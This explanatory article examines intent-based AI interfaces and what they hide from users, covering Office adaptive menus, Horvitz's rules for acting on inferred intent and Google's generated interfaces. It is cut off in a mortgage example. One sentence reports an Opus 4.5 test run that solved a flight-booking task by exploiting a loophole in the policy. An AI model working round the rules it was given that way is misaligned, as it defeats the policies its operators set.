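# Intent-based AI interfaces and the complexity they hide from users

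## How intent-based interfaces work and what they can hide

An intent-based interface lets a person state a desired outcome and leaves the steps to the system. For example, someone can ask an assistant for a cheap flight, a working web page or a tidied spreadsheet and receive it without picking the filters, menus or formulas. The idea predates chatbots. Microsoft Office once changed its menus automatically based on what each person seemed to use. Large language models have spread the approach much further because they accept requests in ordinary words and developers can connect them to browsers, files and payment services. An AI system that carries out several steps with such tools is called an agent.

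Intent-based interfaces save users work by choosing the steps needed to carry out a request. They also decide what the request meant, which options to drop and which company's service to call, usually without showing the user these decisions. Few people want to know how their e-mail travels, but most would want to know if an assistant had skipped the cheapest airline.

### From commands to outcomes

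In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2023) divided the history of computing into three paradigms. In batch processing, which began about 1945, people submitted a complete job on punched cards and collected the printout later, often the next morning. A mistake in the cards could spoil the run. Time-sharing brought command-based interaction around 1964. Users could now see the result of each command before choosing the next, so they could start without a fully formed goal. Command lines and graphical interfaces both work this way. In the newest paradigm, which Nielsen called intent-based outcome specification, the user describes the desired result but not how to reach it.

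Nielsen's example was a magazine cover with a cowboy in a space suit under two red moons. In 2021 it would have taken hundreds of Photoshop commands, whereas Bing Image Creator produced four candidates from one sentence within seconds. He disliked the space suits and thought the tools of the day gave poor support for refining them. He also warned that, more generally, people who do not know how a system did something can have a harder time correcting it.

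*Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen's later revision of his account, argues that users who delegate work stop operating the software and start supervising it, like someone who gives up driving to manage a chauffeur. Carrying out the task becomes easy, and the user's main effort goes into checking whether the result fits the goal. In the revision, a usable intent must specify a desired outcome, constraints on acceptable behaviour, and a delegation boundary, which limits what the system may do by itself. Both essays are an expert's argument and report no experiments, although Nielsen draws on decades of human-factors research into people who supervise other kinds of automation.

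### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) sets out two concepts from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman that help show what the user gains and loses. The gulf of execution, which runs from a person's goals to the state of the machine, is wide when people know what they want but cannot find the commands for it. Designers narrow it by matching commands to the way users think. The gulf of evaluation, which runs from the state of the machine back to the person's goals, is wide when people cannot tell what the machine did or whether it helped. Designers narrow it with displays that are easy to perceive, interpret and judge.

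Smashing Magazine's *The Death Of The Button* compares two ways to buy a plane ticket. It lists ten steps on a conventional travel site, including choosing "Round Trip" in a menu, entering cities, dates and passengers, filtering by price, scanning dozens of results and completing a three-page checkout. With an intent-based interface, the user instead makes a single request for a non-stop flight to Chicago next weekend that costs under $300 and arrives before 5 pm.

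That sentence almost closes the gulf of execution. The ten steps were tedious, but they showed the traveller which filters were on, how many flights met them, and perhaps that $315 bought a much better departure time. An assistant that returns one flight leaves out this information. The traveller can still check the stated conditions, since the ticket shows a price and an arrival time, but checking thoroughly whether a better flight was available means going back to the travel site.

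A small study found the same difficulty with a different kind of task. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, watched eight people use an experimental agent in Microsoft Excel to work out restocking orders for a food warehouse. The agent paused at each step, described it in plain words and highlighted the affected cells, so it hid less than an agent that returns only a finished sheet. Still, one participant could not tell why it had picked one option over others. Four said the computed values hid the logic behind them, and five hesitated to correct a step because they could not predict what else would change. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, but inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since six participants used spreadsheets daily and all eight often used language models.

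A text box does not narrow the gulf of execution for everyone. Nielsen thought that half the population of rich countries was probably not articulate enough to get good results from the chatbots of 2023. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support people's agency, points to another obstacle, which Subramonyam and colleagues have called envisioning. Users have to imagine how the system will interpret their prompt.

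### Between the request and the result

To handle the flight request, an assistant has to read it, fill in missing details, choose a model and tools, act, and report back. This can hide five things from the user: how the assistant interpreted the request, what the alternatives were, how the provider intervened, what steps the assistant took, and who is responsible.

The system first forms an inferred intent, its estimate of what the user wants, from the user's words and perhaps from past behaviour or context. "Next weekend" may mean the coming Saturday or the one after. "Find me a flight" may or may not include permission to buy it, which is a question about Nielsen's delegation boundary. Smashing Magazine recommends that the system state its interpretation ("Searching for non-stop flights to Chicago under $300…") so that the user can catch a mistake at once. This helps, but if the system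 reuses the user's words, it also repeats their ambiguities.

Even a correctly read request leaves things open. This one omits the departure city, number of passengers, cabin class and return date, all of which the travel site would have asked for, and it does not choose between O'Hare and Midway. The system must either ask or make an unstated choice. If it doesn't ask, a traveller who receives a flight to O'Hare may never learn that a cheaper one went to Midway. Poor guessing about users' goals is an old problem, which Eric Horvitz complained of in a 1999 paper that *HumanAgencyBench* cites. The obvious remedy is to ask clarifying questions, but each one hands back some of the work that the user hoped to avoid. Nielsen's rule of thumb is to look for the smallest intervention that prevents the largest mistake.

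An agent also has to choose which websites to search and which services to call, and in some products a component called a model router chooses which model answers each message. The provider can most easily intervene for its own purposes when these choices are made. It might route requests to save money, restrict some of them for safety, or favour sellers that pay it a commission. The traveller, who sees one flight, could not tell which of these had happened, or whether the search was an ordinary one.

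Users may not see how an agent carries out a task. People who test agents keep a transcript of each run, which according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) includes the reasoning steps, tool calls and intermediate states as well as the final output. Users see only what the product shows them. It may show the reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, in full, in summary or not at all. Users can have good reason to ask how an agent got a result even when they are happy with it. In one test described in the paper, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 solved a customer's flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the policy, although it failed the test as written.

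The agent's final report is also model output, so it can be wrong. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* distinguishes the statement "I have booked the flight" from the outcome, which is whether a booking exists. Nielsen wants agents to issue a receipt after acting, listing what they changed, which systems they touched, what they assumed and what the user can still undo. That receipt could still omit who is responsible for the result. The model's developer, the company that runs the assistant, the travel site, the airline and the payment service may all be involved in booking one ticket, and a confirmation message might not identify which of them will deal with a wrong date.

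### What systems assume about the user's intent

Systems handle gaps in different ways, partly because their designers make different assumptions about what the user has in mind. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues reviewed 198 interactive AI systems to identify these assumptions in *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026). They started with 1,352 records of human-computer interaction research published since 2016 and kept the papers that presented a concrete system for open-ended tasks such as writing, coding and design. They coded each system on six facets of intent: grain (how general it is), gap (what it leaves open), commitment (how firmly the user holds it), explicitness (how directly the user expresses it), provenance (who shaped it) and temporal scope (how long the system carries it forward).

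The gap facet is the most directly relevant to unstated choices. The flight examples in the last column are illustrations and do not come from the review.

| Gap | What the design assumes | A common way to close it | In the flight request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained | Any reasonable choice will satisfy the user | The system fills in a default, which the user can edit | The seat, for a traveller who does not mind |
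| Underexpressed | The user has an answer in mind and has not conveyed it | The system proposes an interpretation for the user to confirm or correct | The departure city |
| Indeterminate | The user has no answer yet, but would reject some options on seeing them | The system offers candidates and the user reacts | Whether a 6 am start is worth a saving of $60 |

The same omission from a request can fall into any of these rows. If an assistant assumes a traveller doesn't care which seat they get, but the traveller has a bad knee and always takes the aisle, they may only discover the mistake on the plane. In the systems under review, defaults mostly occurred alongside what Ram and colleagues call autonomous completion, in which the system decides something the user never constrained, sometimes without the user's knowledge.

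Commitment was the least developed facet. Almost all of the systems treated a tentative wish the same way as a settled intention. This does little harm in a drawing program, but a booking agent might buy a ticket for someone who was only wondering about Chicago. When the user and the software shaped an intent together, few systems recorded which parts came from each. Ram and colleagues warn that people may come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea.

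The review is less informative about commercial products than its size suggests, because it covers published research systems and its selection rules exclude operational control. A ticket-buying agent, for example, would probably not qualify. Two people independently coded a quarter of the papers, and only one person coded each of the rest.

### The case for hiding complexity

The best argument for hiding this complexity from users is still a law that the computer scientist Larry Tesler formulated around 1984. Tesler held that every application contains some complexity that nobody can remove, so the user, the application's developer or the platform's developer has to deal with it. Tognazzini (1998) restated the law in *The Complexity Paradox*, writing that one can only shift the burden. On this view, a company that replaces ten steps with a sentence has taken on work that its customers used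 to do, and should get credit for it. *The Law of Conservation of Complexity*, a web page that collects comments on Tesler's law, includes Norman's comment that cars grow more complex every year and that this hidden complexity makes driving simpler and safer.

A Smashing Magazine article goes much further, presenting the elimination of the interface as the goal of modern web design. It would judge software by how well it solves a problem and gets out of the way, rather than by the clicks and time on the page that the industry has long counted. One of its examples is Goblin.tools, a site for neurodivergent people and anyone who feels overwhelmed, which turns a vague task such as preparing for a job interview into a checklist. More controls would not help a person who finds planning exhausting. The article would also replace most "Are you sure?" messages with an easy undo, but keep explicit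 confirmation for payments and other high-stakes actions. That exception is important because it is harder to undo an action once an agent has sent an e-mail or bought a ticket.

A 2007 book by Kay Hammer and Tina Timmerman connects Tesler's law, which is about effort, with the objection to hidden complexity, which is mostly about information. They independently arrived at a principle similar to Tesler's and added that designers can simplify complex computation only by explicitly representing less. If they are right, a system that takes over the user's work will usually also show the user less.

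Progressive disclosure, the standard compromise, shows a summary first and the details only when the user asks for them. Nielsen's *Progressive Disclosure* says four decades of evidence show that it helps novices learn faster and make fewer errors, though experts need one extra click. He expects AI answers and long-running agents to need such layers even more than settings screens do. A flight assistant could show one result above a line such as "one adult, economy, 11 other flights matched". The technique depends on the provider being willing to put the relevant facts in the second layer and the user having some reason to open it.

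### The worry about understanding and objecting

Controls also show people what a machine is doing and let them stop it. In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI running in the background, with few controls, erodes people's ability to understand, anticipate and intervene. They point to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where the alarms failed to convey pressure and coolant levels and a single-line printer delivered updates too slowly for the operators to use. A reactor is a strained comparison for a travel assistant, and their proposed remedy, physical buttons that move to show the state of the system, exists mainly as a concept with early prototypes. Their point about responsibility applies better. Citing the researcher Madeleine Elish, they observe that automation often shifts responsibility to people only at the moment of failure, without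 giving them the tools to act. A traveller who had no part in choosing the date may likewise discover the mistake at the airport, with the ticket in their own name.

*Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) reviews 27 articles and finds repeated concern that seamless design, though convenient, hinders reflection and informed decisions. Some products bury explanations under several layers of settings. In one study it cites, ChatGPT users who wanted to keep their chat history but withhold their conversations from model training had to find a request form hidden in a page of frequently asked questions. None of the participants managed it, which shows that a product can offer a control that people can't use in practice. The review looked only for harms, so it doesn't measure how often seamless design does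 more good than harm.

Nielsen welcomes intent-based interaction but shares part of the worry. He thinks users who never need to learn how a system works, or make decisions in it, will lose the skill to judge its results. That would encourage overreliance, which means accepting a system's output more than its quality or fit warrants.

### Transparency, accountability and contestability

Complaints about hidden complexity often conflate three separate questions. Transparency is whether a user can find out what the system did and on what basis. Accountability is whether an identifiable party must answer for the system's actions. Contestability is whether a user can challenge those actions and have them corrected or reversed.

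Suppose the agent buys a non-refundable ticket to Chicago for the wrong Saturday and provides a complete log of how it interpreted "next weekend", which sites it searched and why it preferred this fare. The system is transparent, but the traveller still loses the money because the airline blames the assistant and the assistant's terms of service put all purchases at the user's risk.

A different company might keep its logs private but refund any ticket booked for the wrong date. The traveller can then contest the purchase and a known party answers for it, but nobody explains the error, and the next request may go wrong in the same way. If the fare allows free cancellation, the traveller can reverse the purchase without anyone accepting responsibility. A company can also be held accountable without the user getting anything back, as when a regulator fines it for steering customers towards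 sellers that paid it, but the customers are left with the tickets they bought.

Ram and colleagues propose that systems record who introduced each part of an intent, so that responsibility for the outcome can be assigned accordingly and users can dispute it. Such a record would show whether the traveller or the agent chose the Saturday. It would do little to help a traveller who paid $290 because the agent never searched the site with a $240 fare, since nothing on the ticket gives them a reason to complain.

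## Microsoft Office and the early experiments with adaptive menus

In 1993, long before Microsoft had a chatbot, its research division started Lumière, a project to observe people using Excel, estimate what they were trying to do and offer suitable help. Part of that work was released in Office 97. Office 2000 then used a simpler kind of inference to decide which commands its menus would show, and experiments with similar menus measured what users gained and lost.

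### Lumière and the Office Assistant

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a paper that dates from 1998, describes how the researchers first tested whether human experts could infer users' goals and give useful help. They gave people of varying skill a set of Excel tasks and told them that an experimental help system would track their work and sometimes offer advice. The advice really came from experts in another room, who could see the screen but did not know the tasks. The experts managed to identify goals, sometimes after a period of confusion, but they were typically unsure what help would be worth giving. People took the advice seriously even when it was wrong, and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts saw this as proof that they had guessed right, so they gave more of the same advice. Any system that infers intent from behaviour can fall into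 this loop, because its suggestions change the behaviour it observes.

The prototype replaced the experts with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. Someone who wants help is more likely to pause after a burst of activity and to search through several menus. A pause can also mean that the user is distracted, so the network included distraction as a variable, along with the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task.

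As a hypothetical example of how the clues combine, suppose one user in ten wants help at a given moment, and users who want help are three times as likely to pause as those who don't. A pause then raises the odds that a user wants help from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If users who want help are also five times as likely to search through the menus, and the two clues are otherwise independent, seeing both raises the odds to 15:9, a probability of about 63%.

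The full prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem in Excel and recognised about 600 terms in typed questions. It gave older actions less weight and kept a profile of each user's competence. When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, a small window opened with suggestions. Users could change the threshold with a "volume control" in the window. If they ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and closed.

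Only a small part of Lumière reached the Office Assistant, the animated character that Microsoft shipped with Office 97. The Assistant covered thousands of goals, but with shallower models. It kept no profile of the user, considered only a few recent actions and did not combine them with the words of the user's question. Microsoft also left out the feature that offered help whenever the user seemed likely to need it, so Lumière's inferences appeared only when the user asked for help.

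The Assistant, best known as a paper clip, still became notorious for interrupting people with tips. Microsoft had not included Lumière's estimate of whether the person wanted help, so the interruptions could not have been based on it. The Assistant is therefore poor evidence about whether software can infer intent well enough to be useful.

### Menus that hid commands

The Assistant made suggestions alongside the program without changing its controls, whereas Office 2000 changed the menus themselves. As Findlater and McGrenere (2004) describe in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, each menu first opened in a short version with only some of its commands. To see the rest, the user had to hover for a few seconds or click an arrow at the bottom. A command chosen from the long menu joined the short one the next time, and dropped out again after a period without use. Users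 could reset the record of their behaviour that determined these changes, or turn the feature off, but they could not view or edit the record.

The short menus addressed a real problem. Findlater and McGrenere had 20 weeks of Word usage logs from an administrative assistant who had turned the adaptive menus off. Three of the 15 commands in the File menu accounted for 91% of her selections from it, so she had to look past 12 others that she rarely or never used.

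Office 2000 hid little compared with an assistant that returns a single flight. The arrow showed that there were more commands, and one click revealed them. But the short menu didn't indicate which commands were missing, so users had to suspect that something useful was there before looking for it.

### When to act on a guess

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, who worked on Lumière, set out a general rule for acting on inferred intent. His example was LookOut, an experimental add-on to Microsoft's Outlook e-mail program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment. Its classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

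There are four possible outcomes, because the system either acts or does not, and the user either wants the action or does not. Horvitz assigns a utility to each and recommends acting only when the expected utility of acting is higher. Let B be what the user gains when the system takes a wanted action instead of doing nothing, and C what the user loses when it takes an unwanted one. If the probability that the user wants the action is p, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C more than waiting. This is positive when p exceeds the threshold

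p* = C / (B + C)

Suppose a correct action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 3. The system should then act only if the probability that it is right is above 0.75. An error that the user cannot see and undo does more damage before anyone finds it. If that raises the loss to 9, the threshold rises to 0.9. These numbers are only illustrations, but for the same reason a system should be surer of a guess when the user cannot see what it does.

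The threshold also rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted window is more disruptive then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm.

A system can also ask the user before acting. A question usually bothers people less than an unwanted action, but it is less useful than getting the right thing done. Suppose asking gains 0.8 if the user wants the action and loses 0.2 if not, while a wrong action still loses 3. The system should then do nothing below a probability of 20%, ask between 20% and 93%, and act above 93%. The Excel user at 63% would get a question. The threshold for acting rises from 75% to 93% because the system can now ask instead, which loses little if the user doesn't want the action.

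Horvitz also wanted systems to do less when they were unsure. If LookOut could not find a specific day and time in a message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user.

The rule's results depend on who sets the utilities and what those utilities include. LookOut let users set the utilities, or set the thresholds directly. A company that sets them could give weight to its own profits or leave out harms that are hard to measure. Suppose that hiding a command saves a tenth of a second whenever the user opens the menu for something else, and adds three seconds when the user needs that command. The rule would then hide any command that the user needs on fewer than about 3% of occasions. It would hide 12 of the 15 commands in the administrative assistant's File menu, but the calculation leaves out what she might lose by never finding out what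 one of them does.

### Testing menus that change themselves

Early results were mixed. In a 1985 experiment by Greenberg and Witten, people found names faster in a telephone directory that adapted by shortening the path to frequent choices. In *Dynamic versus static menus*, Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989) had 63 people complete 24 tasks, half with menus in a fixed order and half with menus that kept moving the most frequent choices to the top. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) cites that work as evidence that constant reordering can slow people down and leave them less satisfied.

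Findlater and McGrenere compared a static menu with an adaptive one, which the software changes, and an adaptable one, which the user changes. All three were split menus, with up to four items above a dividing line for quick access. Twenty-seven students each made the same 200 selections twice with every menu, and the researchers compared times on the second run. The selections came from an administrative assistant's log and represented about four weeks of her work. The researchers changed the labels so that the students couldn't rely on knowing Word.

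| Menu | Who chose the top items | Mean time, all 27 students | Mean time, the 22 who customised | Students who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | The researchers, who knew the task in advance | 307 seconds | 302 seconds | 4 |
| Adaptable | The student | 319 seconds | 301 seconds | 15 |
| Adaptive | The software, from frequent and recent choices | 332 seconds | 327 seconds | 8 |

The static menu beat the adaptive one whatever order students used them in. The adaptable menu also beat the adaptive one, except among students who used the adaptable menu first. Four of the five students who did not customise effectively were in that group. They had not yet seen a menu with useful items at the top, and Findlater and McGrenere concluded that people may need an example before they see the point of customising.

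The times overstate the advantage of the two fastest menus. The static menu was better than any real product could be, because no designer knows in advance which four commands each person will use most. The table also excludes the average of 142 seconds that students spent customising. Those who customised saved about 26 seconds per run compared with the adaptive menu, so they would need more than five runs, or roughly five months of the administrative assistant's menu use, to recover that time.

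The adaptive menu may have done badly partly because it moved items away from where people expected them. Later designs copied the predicted commands to a separate area and left the originals in place. Findlater and Gajos report that users were faster with this design than with one that moved the commands, and that they preferred it.

In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) used the copying design to test whether users need to understand the predictions. Twenty-three people looked for buttons in a version of Word with an extra toolbar of eight changing buttons. In the predictable version, the toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons. In the other version, its contents changed at random to simulate an algorithm too complex for users to follow. The researchers fixed the sequence so that the toolbar contained the right button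 either 50% or 70% of the time.

Raising the toolbar's accuracy from 50% to 70% cut the average time for a set of tasks from 197 to 177 seconds. When the toolbar contained the button people needed, they used it there 86% of the time, up from 71%. Greater predictability made no significant difference to speed or toolbar use, but it raised people's average rating of how in control they felt from 3.7 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Greater accuracy raised that rating by nearly as much.

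These results suggest that people can do well with a system they do not understand, but mistakes here were easy to recover from. Users could see at a glance whether the toolbar had the right button, and if it did not, the original was still in its usual place. Users of the random toolbar often assumed that it was trying to guess what they needed or to help them. If people can see a purpose in random changes, they may also fail to notice when a system serves a purpose other than theirs.

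*A Probabilistic Mental Model for Estimating Disruption* applied Horvitz's kind of reasoning to menus by weighing the disruption a change would cause against the time it would save. It estimated disruption from experiments with 48 participants. In a usability test with only eight people, its menus performed about as well as split menus and could reduce disruption.

### Commands that users never learn about

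Timing how fast people find a command does not measure whether they are aware of the other commands available. Findlater and McGrenere (2007) tried to measure this awareness in *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*. They cite a survey of 53 Word users in which many wanted unused functions "tucked away", but many also said it was important to be able to keep discovering new ones.

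Their experiment used 30 people with little or no experience of PowerPoint. One group of ten worked with the full set of 260 commands throughout. Another started with a minimal version of 44 commands, and a third could see the other commands, but these were marked and blocked. After a simple task, everyone did a harder one with the full set. The researchers then showed participants 20 real commands that they had not needed, mixed with five invented ones, and asked which they remembered.

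In the simple task, people who used the minimal version found commands faster than those with the full set, and nine out of ten said they would rather go on using it. But after a correction for guessing, they recognised an average of 3.1 of the 20 unused commands, against 7.1 for those who had the full set from the start. Part of this gap comes from the correction, because the minimal group claimed to remember more of the invented commands. Before the correction, the minimal group recognised 36% of the real commands and the full-set group 46%. Despite this difference in awareness, the groups took about equally long to find advanced commands in the harder task, though Findlater and McGrenere thought the experiment was probably too small to detect an effect on speed.

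These versions of PowerPoint were fixed in advance, so they did not learn from anyone's behaviour. Findlater and McGrenere tested adaptive split menus in studies published in 2008 and 2009. As Findlater and Gajos summarise them, menus that predicted people's needs more accurately were faster to use but left people less aware of features they had not used. The follow-up found that high accuracy also hurt performance on new tasks. A split menu still lists every command, so the loss of awareness came from directing people's attention elsewhere.

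### Shneiderman and Maes

Many of these experiments bear on a debate between two computer scientists, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes, at two conferences in 1997. Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects and see the effect at once. He wanted interfaces that users could understand, predict and control, and he carried this position into a 2026 proposal for control panels. Maes favoured interface agents, programs that learn what a user needs and take over some of the work. Findlater and McGrenere summarise the agent side as believing that the right algorithm could let people concentrate on their tasks instead of managing their tools.

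The 2004 experiment gives Shneiderman's side some support, since the adaptive menu was slower than the static one and most students preferred to choose the items themselves. In an earlier field study of Word users by McGrenere and colleagues, 65% favoured an interface they could adapt themselves and 15% favoured the adaptive menus of Office 2000. That interface also let people remove commands they did not want, so some may have liked its simplicity more than the control it gave them.

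His side has more trouble with the evidence that people often don't use the control they have. Wendy Mackay's study of Unix users found that they customised little because they lacked time or interest, or found it difficult. In the 2004 experiment, five of the 27 students did not customise effectively even though they had instructions, a break set aside for customising, and buttons that moved an item with one click.

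The toolbar experiment supports Maes, since better predictions saved time whether or not people could follow the logic behind them. Software can also sometimes do things that many users would struggle to do themselves. Findlater and Gajos describe SUPPLE, a system that measures a person's motor abilities and generates a layout to suit them. In a test with 17 participants, those with motor impairments were faster and more accurate with their personal layouts than with the manufacturer's, and strongly preferred them. Able-bodied participants were also faster with their personal layouts, but preferred the look of the original.

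The awareness studies raise a harder problem for the agent side, because a better algorithm does not solve it. The menus with the most accurate predictions left people knowing the least about the rest of the program. Findlater and Gajos suggest that efficiency may matter more in an application people use only occasionally, and awareness more in one they are expected to master.

The evidence on menus favours software that makes predictions without moving familiar controls and also lets users make their own changes. Findlater and McGrenere proposed that the software could periodically suggest items to add or remove. The menu evidence doesn't settle the argument about agents that act by themselves, whose mistakes can be much harder to undo than a bad menu prediction.

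### Microsoft's guidelines

Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), which Horvitz co-wrote, turned much of this thinking into advice for designers. Its 18 guidelines include limiting disruptive changes when a system adapts, which menus that kept rearranging themselves failed to do. They also include making an explanation available for why the system behaved as it did. Office 2000 did not explain its menus, and users could not inspect the record that shaped them.

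Other guidelines closely follow Horvitz's 1999 principles. Designers should make unwanted help easy to dismiss and mistakes easy to correct, so that a wrong guess causes less trouble. When the user's goal is unclear, the system should prompt for clarification or do less, as LookOut did when it opened the calendar at a likely week. Users should also have overall control of what the system monitors and how it behaves.

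The guidelines come closest to addressing the problem of awareness with the rule that a system should make clear what it can do. They have no rule about showing users the options that a system left out.

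## Google's generated interfaces

In November 2025 Google launched a system that produces generated interfaces, which are whole pages or tools that a model writes in answer to a single request. Someone who asks Google about mortgages might get a working calculator that no designer has checked. Office 2000's short menus showed a selection of commands from fuller menus that Microsoft's designers had written. A generated page has no fuller version, so users cannot uncover what the model left out.

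### How a prompt becomes a page

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025), the post that announced the launch, describes the system as Google's Gemini 3 Pro model plus tools, detailed instructions, and small programs that repair the model's output. The tools include web search and image generation. A server can return their results to the model, which improves the page, or send them straight to the user's browser, which is more efficient.

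*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the launch, reproduces about 3,000 words of instructions from an early prototype. Under these instructions, the model should build an interactive application even when a sentence would do, so a question about the time should produce a clock. If a visitor to Singapore asks for a sightseeing run of up to 10 km, the model should look up the coordinates of their hotel, draw one to three routes on a map and mark the sights. The system also gives the model the date and, if the user shares it, their location.

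Before writing any code, the model must interpret the request, plan the content, run searches, think of about 12 features and discard the weak or unverified ones. It must search for facts about people, places and events instead of relying on what it learned in training. These rules guard against invented facts, but they don't require the model to state its assumptions. The model must keep its content plan off the visible page and output only the page's code, with no explanation. The page must not save anything in the browser.

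The prototype's nine repair programs, called post-processors, then work on the code. One inserts the keys that a page needs to use services such as Google Maps, another adds code that reports errors while the page is running, and most of the others fix common coding mistakes. None of them checks whether the page's assumptions suit the person who asked for it.

### Where people can use it

At launch, Google offered these pages to paying subscribers in the United States through AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, and began testing them in the Gemini app. In May, Tarre (2026) reported in *Google overhauls Search with new AI-powered interface* that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users and that Google would make the feature free for everyone in Search that summer. The feature launched worldwide in English in AI Mode in August, according to Google's *5 new ways to level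 up your learning with Search*, and began appearing in AI Overviews, the generated summaries on the main results page. Search Engine Journal reported that Google expected to finish the AI Overviews rollout within weeks. Gadget Hacks found that Google was still showing the experimental versions in the Gemini app to only some users.

Google says that Search adds an interactive tool when the model detects that one would help users understand the topic, even if they did not ask for it. *Generative UI Could Turn Google Into Your Booking.com* (Manic, 2026) says that OpenAI now builds answers as interfaces too.

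### What Google's raters preferred

Google's researchers compared five ways of answering the same prompt. They randomly sampled 100 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and removed eight as potentially nonsensical or sensitive. They also wrote or chose 100 information-seeking prompts, such as "is 897 prime?" and "Which phone is the best?". Raters saw two answers side by side and could prefer either or stay neutral. Two raters judged each result.

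The researchers converted these choices into scores using Elo, a rating method from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 64 points means the higher-rated side should win about 59% of the time, and a lead of 299 points, about 85%. In the last two columns of the table, the first figure is how often raters preferred the generated interface and the second is how often they preferred the alternative.

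| Format | Elo, LMArena prompts | Elo, information-seeking prompts | Generated interface v this format, LMArena | Generated interface v this format, information-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page made by a human expert | 1,800 | 1,822 | 35.3% v 50.0% | 30.0% v 55.5% |
| Generated interface | 1,736 | 1,727 | | |
| Chatbot answer with headings, lists and tables | 1,438 | 1,386 | 82.8% v 13.9% | 90.5% v 6.5% |
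| Top Google Search result | 1,352 | 1,424 | 90.0% v 6.7% | 73.5% v 19.0% |
| Chatbot answer in plain text | 1,174 | 1,141 | 97.0% v 3.0% | 95.5% v 3.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the generated pages were at least comparable to the experts' work in 50% of cases. That figure combines the 35.3% of comparisons in which raters preferred the generated page with the 14.7% in which they were neutral. The experts were 18 freelance web developers who charged between $100 and $130 a page and typically spent three to five hours on each. They could use AI tools, so the comparison was not strictly between people and machines.

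Jakob Nielsen thinks the top search result is the fairer comparison, because nobody can hire a designer for every search. In *Generative UI from Gemini 3 Pro*, he attributes the 90% preference for generated pages to the effort of using ordinary websites, where visitors have to work through menus and irrelevant material to find an answer. The preference was weaker for information-seeking prompts, which are more like ordinary searches, but people still preferred the generated page almost three-quarters of the time.

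The researchers prepared every answer in advance, so raters did not experience the wait for a generated page, which could often take a minute or two. The comparison also excluded generation time. Showing the page while the model was still writing it cut the wait by about half. Someone who only wants to know the time would probably not wait 30 seconds for a well-designed clock. Google has changed the models in Search since the study and now names Gemini 4 Carbon as its new frontier model there, so the delays and scores may not describe the current product.

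### The Stanford study

In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a different system, built at Stanford around Anthropic's Claude 3.7. It first turns a request into a list of requirements, then into a map of the screens and how each component can respond to a click. A model writes several versions of the page and scores them out of 100 against criteria it wrote for that request. The system improves the best version until one scores at least 90 or it has completed five rounds.

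The researchers used Claude to write 100 test requests and recruited 428 people to compare the responses. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner. The generated interface won 84% of comparisons with Claude's ordinary chat answers and lost 12%. The paper reports "up to a 72% improvement in human preference", which matches the difference between those two figures. Against chat answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the generated interface won 69% to 30%, a difference of 39 points.

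The generated interface's lead over GPT-4o was largest on looks, at 80% to 13%. The lead shrank to 54% to 41% when people judged which answer would let them reach their goal more efficiently. People chose the generated interface 93.8% of the time for data analysis but only half the time for advanced AI and machine learning. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because mathematical material suits plain explanation.

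### Preference and understanding

Both studies give good evidence that people like these pages, but neither tested whether people understood them. The Stanford participants rated how clear the information seemed but did not have to answer questions about it afterwards, and a page can seem clear because it leaves out a complication.

Google's raters were also judging pages made from prompts that other people had written. They could see whether a page looked useful, but not whether its assumptions matched the circumstances of the person who wrote the prompt. The human developers didn't know those circumstances either. Google told them that many prompts might be ambiguous, asked them to guess what the person would appreciate, and refused to answer questions about the prompts. The study therefore compared pages that were all based on guesses, and included no version in which the designer could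 first ask the person what they wanted.

A polished page may discourage people from questioning it. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people interfaces that Claude had generated and asked what they would change. The participants suggested 332 changes, but often said that a finished appearance would have stopped them from considering any. One said that rounded edges and shadows made an interface look finished, whereas plain boxes would have made him think he could still change something. Ten people are too few to show how common this reaction is, but if it is common, the visual quality that people prefer in tests also makes hidden assumptions harder to notice.

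### A mortgage calculator that leaves out $450

Google's example of a generated tool is a loan calculator that compares two mortgages. PPC Land's *google deploys gemini 3 in search with model designed interfaces* suggests that it might have sliders for the loan amount, interest rate and term, and show the monthly payment and total interest. The following case is invented, but it could happen with just those three sliders.

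A buyer asks what a $300,000 mortgage would cost each month. The calculator assumes a term of 30 years and an interest rate of 6.5%, and uses the standard formula for a loan with equal monthly payments:

M = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

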